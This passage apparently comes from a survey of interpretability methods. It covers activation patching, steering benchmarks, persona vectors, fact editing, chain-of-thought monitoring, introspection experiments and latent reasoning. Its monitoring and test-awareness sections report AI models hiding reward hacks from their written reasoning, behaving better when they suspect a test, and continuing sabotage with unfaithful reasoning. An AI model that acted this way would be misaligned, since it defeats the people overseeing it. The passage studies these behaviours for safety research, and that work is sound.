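y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output always equals x. The first hidden number varies with the input, but nothing uses it. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Running the network on 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and running it on 5 gives (5, 0, 5). If patching values from the second run into the first transfers the input, the output should become 5.

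| Direction patched | Hidden numbers after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number only | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number only | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number only | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second equally: (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the diagonal direction in the last row works perfectly, although that direction leaves out the only number that carries the signal. The run on 5 extends 3.54 along this direction and the run on 1 extends 0.71, so the patch adds 2.83 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0). The difference between the runs along this direction comes entirely from the first number, which the network doesn't use. The patch adds part of that difference to the second number, which does affect the output but is never 2 in an unaltered run. A researcher who searched for a direction with the right effect could easily find this one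 and conclude that the network stores its input along it.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is somewhat artificial in such a small network, because one could rotate the hidden layer so that the diagonal direction became the one that carries the signal. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix numbers from different components.

Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences such as one in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives something to someone. The model should supply "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced the circuit for this task and found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used gradients to search that MLP's neurons for a direction that represents which name came first. They measured, in logits, how much of the model's preference for the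 right name each patch removed.

| What they patched | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 47% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the MLP's output | 14% |

It is suspicious that one direction has a large effect when the whole MLP, which includes that direction, has almost none. The third row explains much of this discrepancy. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron space have no effect on anything later. A direction can therefore easily include an unused part that differs between texts. A direction in the residual stream did much better on a comparable test. It removed 141 percent of the preference, so the model preferred the wrong name on average, and it still removed 128 percent without the corresponding unused part.

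Alternatively, the MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch could have separated them. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains such a direction, and it would be strange for a model to be full of signals that cancel exactly. They conclude that successful patching along a direction needs further checks, not that the method is useless. Steering needs these checks at least as much, since an added vector can push activations in a normally dormant direction without relying on an unused one.

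### AxBench and the lead of prompting

If the aim is only to control behaviour, it may not matter whether the model uses the direction. A fair test then compares steering with it to other ways of getting the same behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 500 concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. Most methods learned each concept from up to 144 examples, half of which expressed it. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept.

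The controlled model then answered ordinary requests, and a language model judged how well each answer expressed the concept (C), addressed the request (I) and read fluently (F), giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The combined score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that only partly expresses the concept scores 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 1.5. An answer that talks about the bridge but ignores the request scores zero. Wu and colleagues chose each steering method's strength on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. They also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

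| Method | What it changes to control the model | Detection | Control (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, by a trained edit | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | Weights | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Weights, by a small trained update | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, by a trained vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
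| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's direction | Activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting clearly performed best. Wu and colleagues group LoReFT with the fine-tuning baselines, but it edits activations, not the model's weights, so it counts as direct writing under the definition used here. The gap between prompting and the best direct writing is therefore smaller than the one they emphasise.

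The linear probe's direction was among the best for detecting a concept but among the worst for making the model express it. A probe only has to separate two sets of activations, and a direction that separates them can have little effect on what the model writes.

Wu and colleagues blame the autoencoders' poor result partly on the features' labels, which often described single words instead of broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervised data to help choose and label features, and came close to LoRA's score. This makes the features look more useful than the earlier result suggested, but the method needs labelled examples, and part of the appeal of autoencoders is that they don't.

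Some newer methods have beaten prompting on AxBench's score. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their all-layer imitation of prompts scored 0.871 on the smaller model, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the larger one, against 1.075. On the smaller model, the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the request. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors added to only four tokens of the prompt. Their best version scored higher than prompting on Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 against 1.060) but lower on the larger Gemma model (0.905 against 1.075).

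AxBench's score leaves out most side effects, and these can be severe. Bao and colleagues had Qwen solve school maths problems while they steered it towards an unrelated concept. It got 97 percent right without steering, 93 percent with a prompt for the concept, 79 percent with the four-token vector, and 7 percent with a vector trained the same way but added at every token.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, therefore compared 23 methods on 15 measures, including knowledge, maths, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. On both Gemma 2 models, no activation method made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did without also doing more damage overall. Prompting also carried over better to other languages. On the smaller model, it kept all of its benefit when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, while a difference-of-means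 vector kept 46 percent. Yang and colleagues give each kind of damage equal weight in their average, so a team that cares mainly about one kind might rank the methods differently.

In *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, who led the AxBench work, rejects computational efficiency as a general argument for steering, though advocates often cite it. Adding a 100-token steering prompt to about 4,000 tokens of text increases the memory that attention needs by roughly 2.5 percent and the computation by well under 1 percent. A vector adds even less, but using one instead of a prompt saves little.

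A better argument for steering is that users have more trouble overriding it. When Bao and colleagues changed the user's request to demand that the model avoid the concept, prompting was the easiest method to override, and steering was more resistant. Zhengxuan Wu likewise cites a trained steering method that kept suppressing a concept under jailbreaks that defeated a prompt. A developer who wants a model to stay within limits has to expect some users to argue with its instructions, and AxBench's main comparison doesn't test for that.

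### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

The best-known difference-of-means vectors in safety work are the "persona vectors" for character traits, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. In Heyman and Vandeputte's description, the procedure starts with 20 training questions, five instructions that bring out a trait such as sycophancy, and five that bring out its opposite. The model answers each question ten times under each instruction, which gives 1,000 replies for the trait and 1,000 for its opposite. A second language model discards replies that are incoherent or fail to show what the instruction asked for. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of remaining replies.

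A developer can use the vector for direct reading, by measuring how far a reply's activations extend along it, or for direct writing, by adding it to the activations or subtracting it from them. The vector comes from a model that was instructed to flatter. The developer would need data from replies without that instruction to tell whether the model uses the same direction when it flatters someone unprompted.

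Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a related method by Lu and colleagues. They took the average activation when a model speaks as its usual assistant and subtracted the average when it plays other characters, such as a bard or a trickster. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. In long, emotional conversations, the activations can drift away from the assistant's end of the axis. Lu and colleagues correct this only when it happens:

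h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. Suppose v is (1, 0) and τ is 2. The activation (3, 3) stays the same because its component along v is 3, which is above the threshold, while (0.5, 3) becomes (2, 3). Lu and colleagues call this "activation capping", though the formula sets a minimum.

In one test with Llama 3.3 70B, a simulated user in distress said they no longer wanted to talk to anyone else. The unaltered model agreed that it should be "just us, forever". With capping, it replied that isolating oneself is unhealthy. According to Lambert, capping reduced harmful replies with little loss of ability. Because capping leaves most activations unchanged, it probably avoids much of the damage that constant steering does, though the maths experiments didn't include it.

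### Suppressing test-awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, the model behaved unusually well but often wrote that it suspected a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model to suppress its recognition of tests. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they used sparse autoencoder features and differences between paired prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. The steered model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

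This is good evidence that changing activations along these directions affects how the model behaves in the tests, but weaker evidence about why. The difference between "fiction" and "real" may include more than a belief about testing, such as how serious the situation seems. Steering can also make a model behave worse simply by disrupting it. Comparison with random vectors of the same size helps rule out disruption, but not an unintended meaning in the vector. The later blackmail experiment with the Jacobian lens adds some support because its directions came from a different method.

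Even if the model mentions tests less often, it may still recognise them without writing about them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* addresses this problem with a model whose replies contain a particular marker more often when the prompt suggests a test. In this 2026 study, adding a sentence to the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's rate close to zero, and steering vectors worked less well. In a real audit, however, such a sentence changes the test, and a capable model might take it as a sign that it is being tested.

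The experiment also does not show how much of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception. thezvi argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that it was not the main reason, because the model also improved in situations that could just as easily have come up in real use. Apollo and thezvi can both be right if recognition mattered in only some tests.

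Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. This recognition has so far had modest effects on behaviour.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as a model for the field because it was so simple. Subtracting one set of activations from another was enough to be useful, and nobody had to reverse-engineer how Claude recognises a test. This is a strong argument for working with activations even without an explanation, but it also means the experiment should not count as one.

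### Training on text and training on activations

Steering changes a model's activations without changing its weights. Most changes to a model's behaviour come from training, which changes the weights and therefore the activations for every text the model later processes. All training "operates on the latent space" if the phrase is used loosely.

On the definition used here, ordinary fine-tuning does not operate on a model's latent space, because it neither reads nor writes activations directly. Engineers choose the texts they want the model to produce, and a program adjusts the weights to make those texts more probable. The program uses activations to compute the gradients, but its objective is defined only in terms of output probabilities. The same is true of LoRA, which trains a small update to the weights instead of training all of them. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction,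 listing prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning as baselines that "do not operate directly on model representations".

The toy model and its twin both give "yes" a probability of 0.88 for prompt A, so a loss that rewards this answer is 0.13 for both. But a loss defined as the squared distance between the final activation and a target, (3, 0, 1), is 1 for the original, whose activation is (3, 1, 1), and 9 for the twin, whose activation is (1, 1, 3). Training with this kind of loss reads activations directly, because the loss is computed from them.

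"Circuit breakers", which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024, are a real example. They train a model so that its activations on harmful texts point in a different direction from the ones it used to have, while its activations on harmless texts stay close to the old ones. Roughly, the loss is

max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) on harmful texts + ‖h_new − h_old‖ on harmless texts

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training involved working with the model's activations, but a company can run the finished model without intervening on them.

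Other methods change activations during training. Latent adversarial training searches for changes to the activations that would make the model misbehave, applies them, and trains the model to behave well anyway. Wu and colleagues classify both latent adversarial training and circuit breakers as representation-based control. Chen and colleagues similarly used a persona vector to steer a model towards an unwanted trait while fine-tuning it on data likely to teach that trait, then removed the vector. They reasoned that fine-tuning would shift the weights less towards the trait if the vector already supplied it.

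A steering vector can be built into a model's weights. Adding αv to the residual stream after a layer, at every token, has exactly the same effect as adding αv to the output bias of that layer's MLP. (If the MLP has no output bias, an engineer can add one.) The edited model behaves like the steered one without any intervention during the run, so using it doesn't involve direct writing, although finding the vector took direct reading.

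Lambert describes another hybrid, by Ye and colleagues, who look for the part of a network that produces a given persona. They run the model on a few hundred texts that fit the persona and score each connection:

score = |weight| × average size of the activation it receives

They then keep the connections with the highest scores and set the rest to zero, removing up to 60 percent of the connections in each layer. The method uses activations to choose which weights to change. Lambert warns that removing so many connections could damage other abilities in ways that coarse tests miss.

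### Editing a fact where researchers located it

Fact editing is the mixed case that researchers have studied most. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to locate the MLP layers that matter when a model recalls a fact, and then changed the weights there. Suppose k is the list of neuron activations that "Eiffel Tower" produces in one MLP, W is the matrix that turns it into the MLP's output, and u is an output that would lead the model to answer "Rome". In simplified form, the edit is

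W′ = W + (u − Wk) kᵀ / ‖k‖²

Multiplying W′ by k gives u, as intended. For activations perpendicular to k, W′ gives the same output as the original matrix, so the edit should have little effect on unrelated facts. The locating step changes activations, and computing the edit requires reading k. The edit itself changes a weight matrix, and the edited model then runs without any intervention on its activations.

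A successful edit doesn't confirm that the fact was stored where the edit was made. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the results of locating a fact did not predict which layer was best to edit, and that edits often worked in layers where the fact supposedly wasn't stored. They point out that many earlier papers had checked a location by editing there and seeing the behaviour change. That check doesn't establish that editing works better where the evidence of storage is stronger, or that editing elsewhere would have failed.

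The subspace illusion is one possible explanation. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction in an MLP is approximately equivalent to a weight edit of this form. An edit can therefore work by activating a normally dormant path through the layer, whether or not the fact is stored there. They also cite evidence that changing one fact often fails to change others that logically depend on it. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still answer related questions as if the tower were in Paris.

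Patching may still correctly identify the locations where an unaltered model retrieves a fact, even though an engineer can override the answer at many others.

| Method | What ends up changed | Where it handles activations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA | Weights | Nowhere, in the sense used here |
| Steering, LoReFT, activation capping | Activations in each run | During use |
| Circuit breakers | Weights | In training, by reading them |
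| Latent adversarial training, steering during fine-tuning | Weights | In training, by writing to them |
| Steering vector built into the weights | Weights | In finding the vector |
| Editing a located fact | Weights | In locating the fact and computing the edit |

### The view that all of these are adaptation

Ostermann and colleagues argue instead that steering is a form of model adaptation and belongs with fine-tuning and prompting, because all three change how a trained model behaves. This grouping makes good sense, since AxBench could compare all three on a single scale, and moving a vector from the running code into the weights does not change the model's replies. Heyman and Vandeputte add that, according to the analysis by Dherin and colleagues, low-rank changes to the weights can represent the effects of all three.

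But this grouping is based on purpose and effect, while the one used here is based on what a method handles, so a method can belong to both. Ostermann and colleagues themselves treat steering as a distinct kind of adaptation. The difference affects what an auditor can detect by comparing a deployed model's weights with the developer's original copy. That comparison can reveal fine-tuning, an edited fact or a vector built into an MLP, but it would miss a steering vector that the company adds while the model runs. To find that, the auditor has to inspect the activations or the code that runs the model.

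## Written reasoning, self-reports and other text about internal states

An auditor who can't inspect a model's activations or the code that runs it can still read what it writes. Some of that text seems to be about the model's internal states, such as the reasoning it writes before answering and its replies when asked what it is thinking. Reading either is a text-only method under the definition used here, even though people often treat both as a look inside the latent space. This classification doesn't depend on how much the text reveals.

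### Why written reasoning can reveal internal computation

Because a model's written steps become part of its input, its later computation can depend on them. In a standard transformer, it often has to. A vector at layer 20 can draw on vectors from layer 19, at its own position and earlier ones, but never on anything from layer 21. Information from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the chosen token. A model with 32 layers can therefore do at most 32 layers of sequential computation before something has to pass through text. A calculation that needs 100 sequential layers has to pass through at least three written tokens.

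This is a good reason to expect difficult reasoning to leave traces in the text, though it doesn't guarantee that a person could understand them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, recommends monitoring these traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It also warns that the ability to do this may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only the model's actions, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor.

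A researcher can test whether an answer depends on a written step without reading or changing any activations. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes 340, then 68, then 408. The researcher changes 340 to 350 and has the model continue from there. If the answer becomes 418, the later computation used the written number. If it stays at 408, the model either didn't need that step or corrected it.

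### Why it can mislead

Even when an answer depends on the written steps, the steps don't necessarily describe everything the model computed while writing them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The activations on the copied sentence lay further along the direction for "aquariums" than when the models were told not to think about the word, a difference that a reader could not have detected from the copied sentence alone.

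Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written thoughts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an experiment on reward hacking from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written thoughts. The share of reward hacks that the thoughts didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end.

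Over the same run, features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, while hacking-related words became 61 percent less common. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Someone who judged the run only by its written reasoning would have thought hacking was declining.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without visible thoughts, so Google attributes the decline to the pressure on the thoughts. The exact percentages may not carry over to other models because they come from only one small run and one comparison.

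Developers may also be able to train models to reason in ways that are easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after earlier training. But a text can predict an output well without describing how the model produced it, so this result is better evidence that the monitor is useful than that the text accurately describes the model's internals.

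### Newer models can do more without writing

The number of layers only limits how much a model can do between written tokens. Until recently, models seemed to do fairly little there. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measure this by the time people typically need for tasks that a model gets right half the time without a chain of thought. This "time horizon" had doubled about once a year since 2019 and reached roughly three minutes with GPT-5.5.

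OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then far exceeded the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 15 to 40 minutes would take two to four years. The same researchers' median prediction had been that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. Their estimate for Astra is rough because it solved nearly all of their tasks, but the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got a similar figure, 30 minutes, from maths alone. Astra's advantage was clearest on tasks that need several steps in sequence, where written reasoning should matter most.

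Part of the reason may be that models have become better at predicting text. The usual measure is perplexity, which falls from 4 to 2 if a model gives every correct next token a probability of one half instead of one quarter. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that some architecture changes and lower perplexity before fine-tuning improve reasoning without a chain of thought. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

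A model that can reason without writing won't necessarily do so when it has room to write. The evidence on what models actually do is less precise than the evidence on what they can do. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests.

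According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, researchers had Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in Anthropic's Mythos line, continue work that already contained small actions compromising a research project. An early version continued the sabotage in 12 percent of cases and a later one in 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview did continue it, its output was much more likely to be unfaithful to its written reasoning. This doesn't show that the reasoning was unwritten. A monitor that compared the reasoning with the output might catch the mismatch, but one with access only to the output would probably miss it.

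### Asking a model about itself

Asking a model what it represents is also a text-only method, and the toy model and its twin show its limits. Suppose both could answer "Which coordinate of your final activation produces the logit of 'yes'?" Any given reply has the same probability under both models, so if one correctly answers "the first", the other gives the same answer and is wrong.

Questions about content are harder to dismiss, since both models might represent the same thing in different coordinates. Lindsey sets four conditions for a self-report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The model must also represent its own state internally, rather than just have a tendency to write a certain word. A model that writes "I am a transformer" meets the first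 condition but may fail the second, because it could have learned the sentence in training.

A test can fail the second condition even when its correct answers come from activations. Ji-An and colleagues sorted texts into two groups according to a Llama model's activations and showed the model labelled examples. The model could then label new texts, but it had probably worked out the labels from the texts rather than by consulting its internal state. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could do as well or better with only the input embeddings, before any layer had run. When the labels came from an arbitrary direction unrelated to the texts' meaning, Llama did little better than always guessing the more common label.

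### Planting a concept and then asking

Lindsey's main experiment avoids this problem by changing the activations but not the text. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey ran the model on "Tell me about bread", saved the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the reply.

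This experiment is mixed because the researcher writes directly to the latent space by adding the vector, as in steering, but learns the result from the model's text. A reply counted as a success only if the model first said it had detected a thought and then correctly named the concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials when vectors were injected at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. The same vectors didn't make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they had not simply made it more agreeable. Random vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

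The explanation in the prompt mattered a good deal. When Lindsey left it out and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative replies from 20 to 42 percent. However, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept.

In another experiment, which didn't rely on telling the model about injections, Lindsey forced the model to answer a question with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the "bread" vector to the activations before the forced answer, the model often said it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Adding the vector only afterwards didn't have this effect. The model's account of its intention therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, and Lindsey could make that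 account false by changing them.

### What the model detects

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the detection result in large open-weight models. The models could often detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably name the concept, and they gave made-up concepts instead. This suggests that they detected an anomaly rather than a particular thought.

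Singh and colleagues questioned whether the models detected the changes to their activations. In Lindsey's design, every trial with changed activations also puts the model in an unusual state. They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which nobody changed the activations directly but the prompt told the model to be obsessed with some concept.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's result when the only choices were an injected thought and no injection, but they also classified many of the gaslight trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added a third option, a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen favoured "no intervention". Both results fit a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues couldn't test Lindsey's Claude model, which might have done better.

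*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that detection relies on a distributed computation in the MLPs and traced it to internal anomaly detection. The ability appeared only after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Removing directions linked to refusal improved detection by about 50 percent, so the models may be able to detect more than they normally report. The findings show that detection involves more than a single crude signal, but they don't conflict with the explanation that Singh and colleagues propose.

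Detecting an anomaly wouldn't be enough for Opus 4.1 to name the concept correctly, as it did in some trials. But the injected vector was also steering the reply, and a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread". The model could have detected an anomaly and then, when it had to name a concept, written the word the vector favoured. Lindsey's requirement that detection come first rules out the possibility that the vector simply made the model write the word, but not this combination of two simpler processes.

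The low success rate is a more immediate problem for auditors than the dispute about introspection. Opus 4.1 missed most of the injected concepts even at the best settings, so a model's failure to report a thought is weak evidence that it had none. The success rate was also measured on states that researchers created, which ordinary prompts almost certainly can't produce, so it may be higher or lower for states that arise in normal use.

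### Embeddings of a model's outputs

Some measures compare a chatbot's replies by passing them through a separate embedding model, which has a latent space of its own. If E(x) is the vector for reply x, the usual measure of similarity between two replies is

similarity(x, y) = E(x) · E(y) / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(y)‖)

Researchers can measure how much a chatbot's answers vary, or whether they have drifted after an update, by taking the cosine of the angle between vectors that represent the answers. Because this comparison takes place in a latent space, people might loosely say that the answers have "moved in latent space".

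Suppose one embedding model gives two of a chatbot's replies the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Another embedding model gives the same replies the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of 0. The chatbot's activations are the same in both comparisons, and each result would be the same if a person had typed the replies. The measure is therefore text-only with respect to the chatbot, though it may still be a good measure of how similar the replies are.

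The classification changes if the researcher makes the embeddings with the chatbot itself, running it on its own replies and averaging the activations at some layer. This is direct reading, as is replaying any transcript through the model that wrote it. To recover the activations from the original conversation, however, the researcher must replay the full conversation, not just the reply.

### Models that reason in activations

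Text is an inefficient medium for a model's intermediate steps. Yu and colleagues point out that a chain of thought for a hard problem can run to thousands of tokens, most of which keep the text coherent rather than advance the reasoning. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits.

Coconut (Hao et al., 2024) uses the final activation h as the next input, instead of a token's embedding, for a number of steps before it returns to writing words. These steps are often called latent or continuous thoughts.

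Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, argue that this gives the first layer the wrong kind of vector. In a small Llama model, they found that final activations and input embeddings had very different distributions, and the early layers had learned to process only embeddings. They think this may explain why methods like Coconut often do worse than written reasoning. Their own method, Latent-SFT, instead feeds back a mixture of token embeddings:

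next input = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … , where α = softmax(Wh / τ)

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the embeddings of every token in the vocabulary, α contains their weights in the mixture, and τ controls how even the weights are. When τ is 1, the weights are the model's next-token probabilities.

To see how much each design passes on, suppose that in the toy model the embedding of "yes" is (1, 0, 0), the embedding of "no" is (0, 1, 0), and τ is 1.

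| Design | Next input after prompt A | Next input after prompt C |
|---|---|---|
| Written token, if the program picks "yes" | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Mixture of embeddings, as in Latent-SFT | (0.88, 0.12, 0) | (0.88, 0.12, 0) |
| Final activation, as in Coconut | (3, 1, 1) | (4, 2, 0) |

The written token doesn't show how close the alternative was. The mixture does, but it can't distinguish A from C. Only Coconut passes on the whole activation, including the third coordinate.

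To train Latent-SFT, Deng and colleagues cut written solutions into segments and compressed each segment into one mixture, which a model had to be able to use to continue the solution. They then trained the model to produce such mixtures itself. Latent-SFT outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions across six maths benchmarks, with reasoning chains 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter. They conclude that one mixture can represent several lines of reasoning at once. They call this superposition, but it is different from the superposition of features.

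With ordinary written reasoning, a monitor can read the exact tokens that the model takes back as input. Coconut's thoughts are activations, so reading them is direct reading and replacing one is direct writing. A text-only monitor can't read them. To understand them, a person needs a probe, a lens or a model trained to describe activations, each of which can introduce errors. Converting each thought into its most probable word would produce logit lens output that looks like a chain of thought, but the model would have used the full vector rather than the word.

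Latent-SFT is less clear-cut. The mixture is a vector that enters where the latent space begins, so a monitor that takes it as input reads activations. But the weights α are also output probabilities, so a monitor that uses only the weights doesn't read activations under the definition used here. Anyone with the weights and the embedding table can calculate the mixture exactly, so the definition treats two descriptions of the same information differently. It is more useful to ask whether the monitor receives the complete mixture or only its most probable words.

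One advantage of latent thoughts is that an investigator with the weights and the text can recompute them later, even if nobody saved them, as long as they involve no random choice. Written reasoning usually involves random sampling, so running the model again may produce different words.

Activations can also pass through the same layers again without becoming a new input. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it chooses a token. A model that runs all of its 32 layers four times can do 128 layers of sequential computation without producing any text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which might help explain its performance without a chain of thought. Each pass produces ordinary activations that a probe could read, but the extra passes produce no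 text for a monitor that reads only the chain of thought.

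## What evidence a claim about internals needs

A claim about a model's internals can be false even when it is based on the model's activations. For example, a researcher can probe every pass of a looped transformer and still draw a false conclusion. Results are also hard to compare because researchers judge sparse autoencoders by how well they rebuild activations, circuits by how well they reproduce a behaviour, and steering vectors by how much they change a behaviour. Barez and colleagues therefore propose testing any mechanistic claim on five dimensions.

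| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match what happens when researchers change the components? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of prompts on which replacing them has a noticeable effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between runs with different random starting points |
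| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | The three scores in the next subsection |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people understand the model? | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting its behaviour |

Several of the measures start from the effect of an intervention. For a set of components S and a prompt x, this effect is

s(S, x) = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

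where M is a number that measures the behaviour, such as a logit. Replacing S is ablation, with zeros or averages as the reference values.

A method that ranks components by importance should give high scores to those with large effects. Correlation alone is a lenient test, because scores of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with effects of 10, 20 and 30. When the scores are meant to estimate the effects, Barez and colleagues also measure the average difference between the two.

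One of their stability measures asks whether a component has the same effect when somebody rewords the prompt:

consistency = 1 − (variance of the effect) / (average squared effect)

If the effect is 2 for one wording and 4 for another, the variance is 1, the average square is 10, and the consistency is 0.9. If the effects are 3 and −3, the consistency is 0.

Only the last dimension concerns people. An explanation can be easy to understand but wrong, and Barez and colleagues complain that current practice often rewards explanations for being persuasive. They want researchers to report results on all five dimensions, even when some are unflattering. They admit that this could be too expensive for large studies, especially the tests with human subjects, and that any threshold for success may be arbitrary.

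### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

The scores for causal validity are simple ratios. For a behaviour B, each M below is an average over prompts that bring out the behaviour:

necessity = 1 − M(S replaced) / M(normal run)

sufficiency = M(everything except S replaced) / M(normal run)

specificity = |effect of replacing S on B| / (sum of |effects| on B and on the control behaviours)

The toy model's final activation for prompt A is (3, 1, 1). M is the "yes" logit, which is 3 in the normal run, and the reference value is zero.

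| Coordinate | "Yes" logit without it | Necessity | "Yes" logit with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first coordinate is necessary and sufficient, and the other two are neither. As with any ablation, the result depends on the reference value. Using the average, 2.67, instead of zero lowers the first coordinate's necessity from 1 to 0.11.

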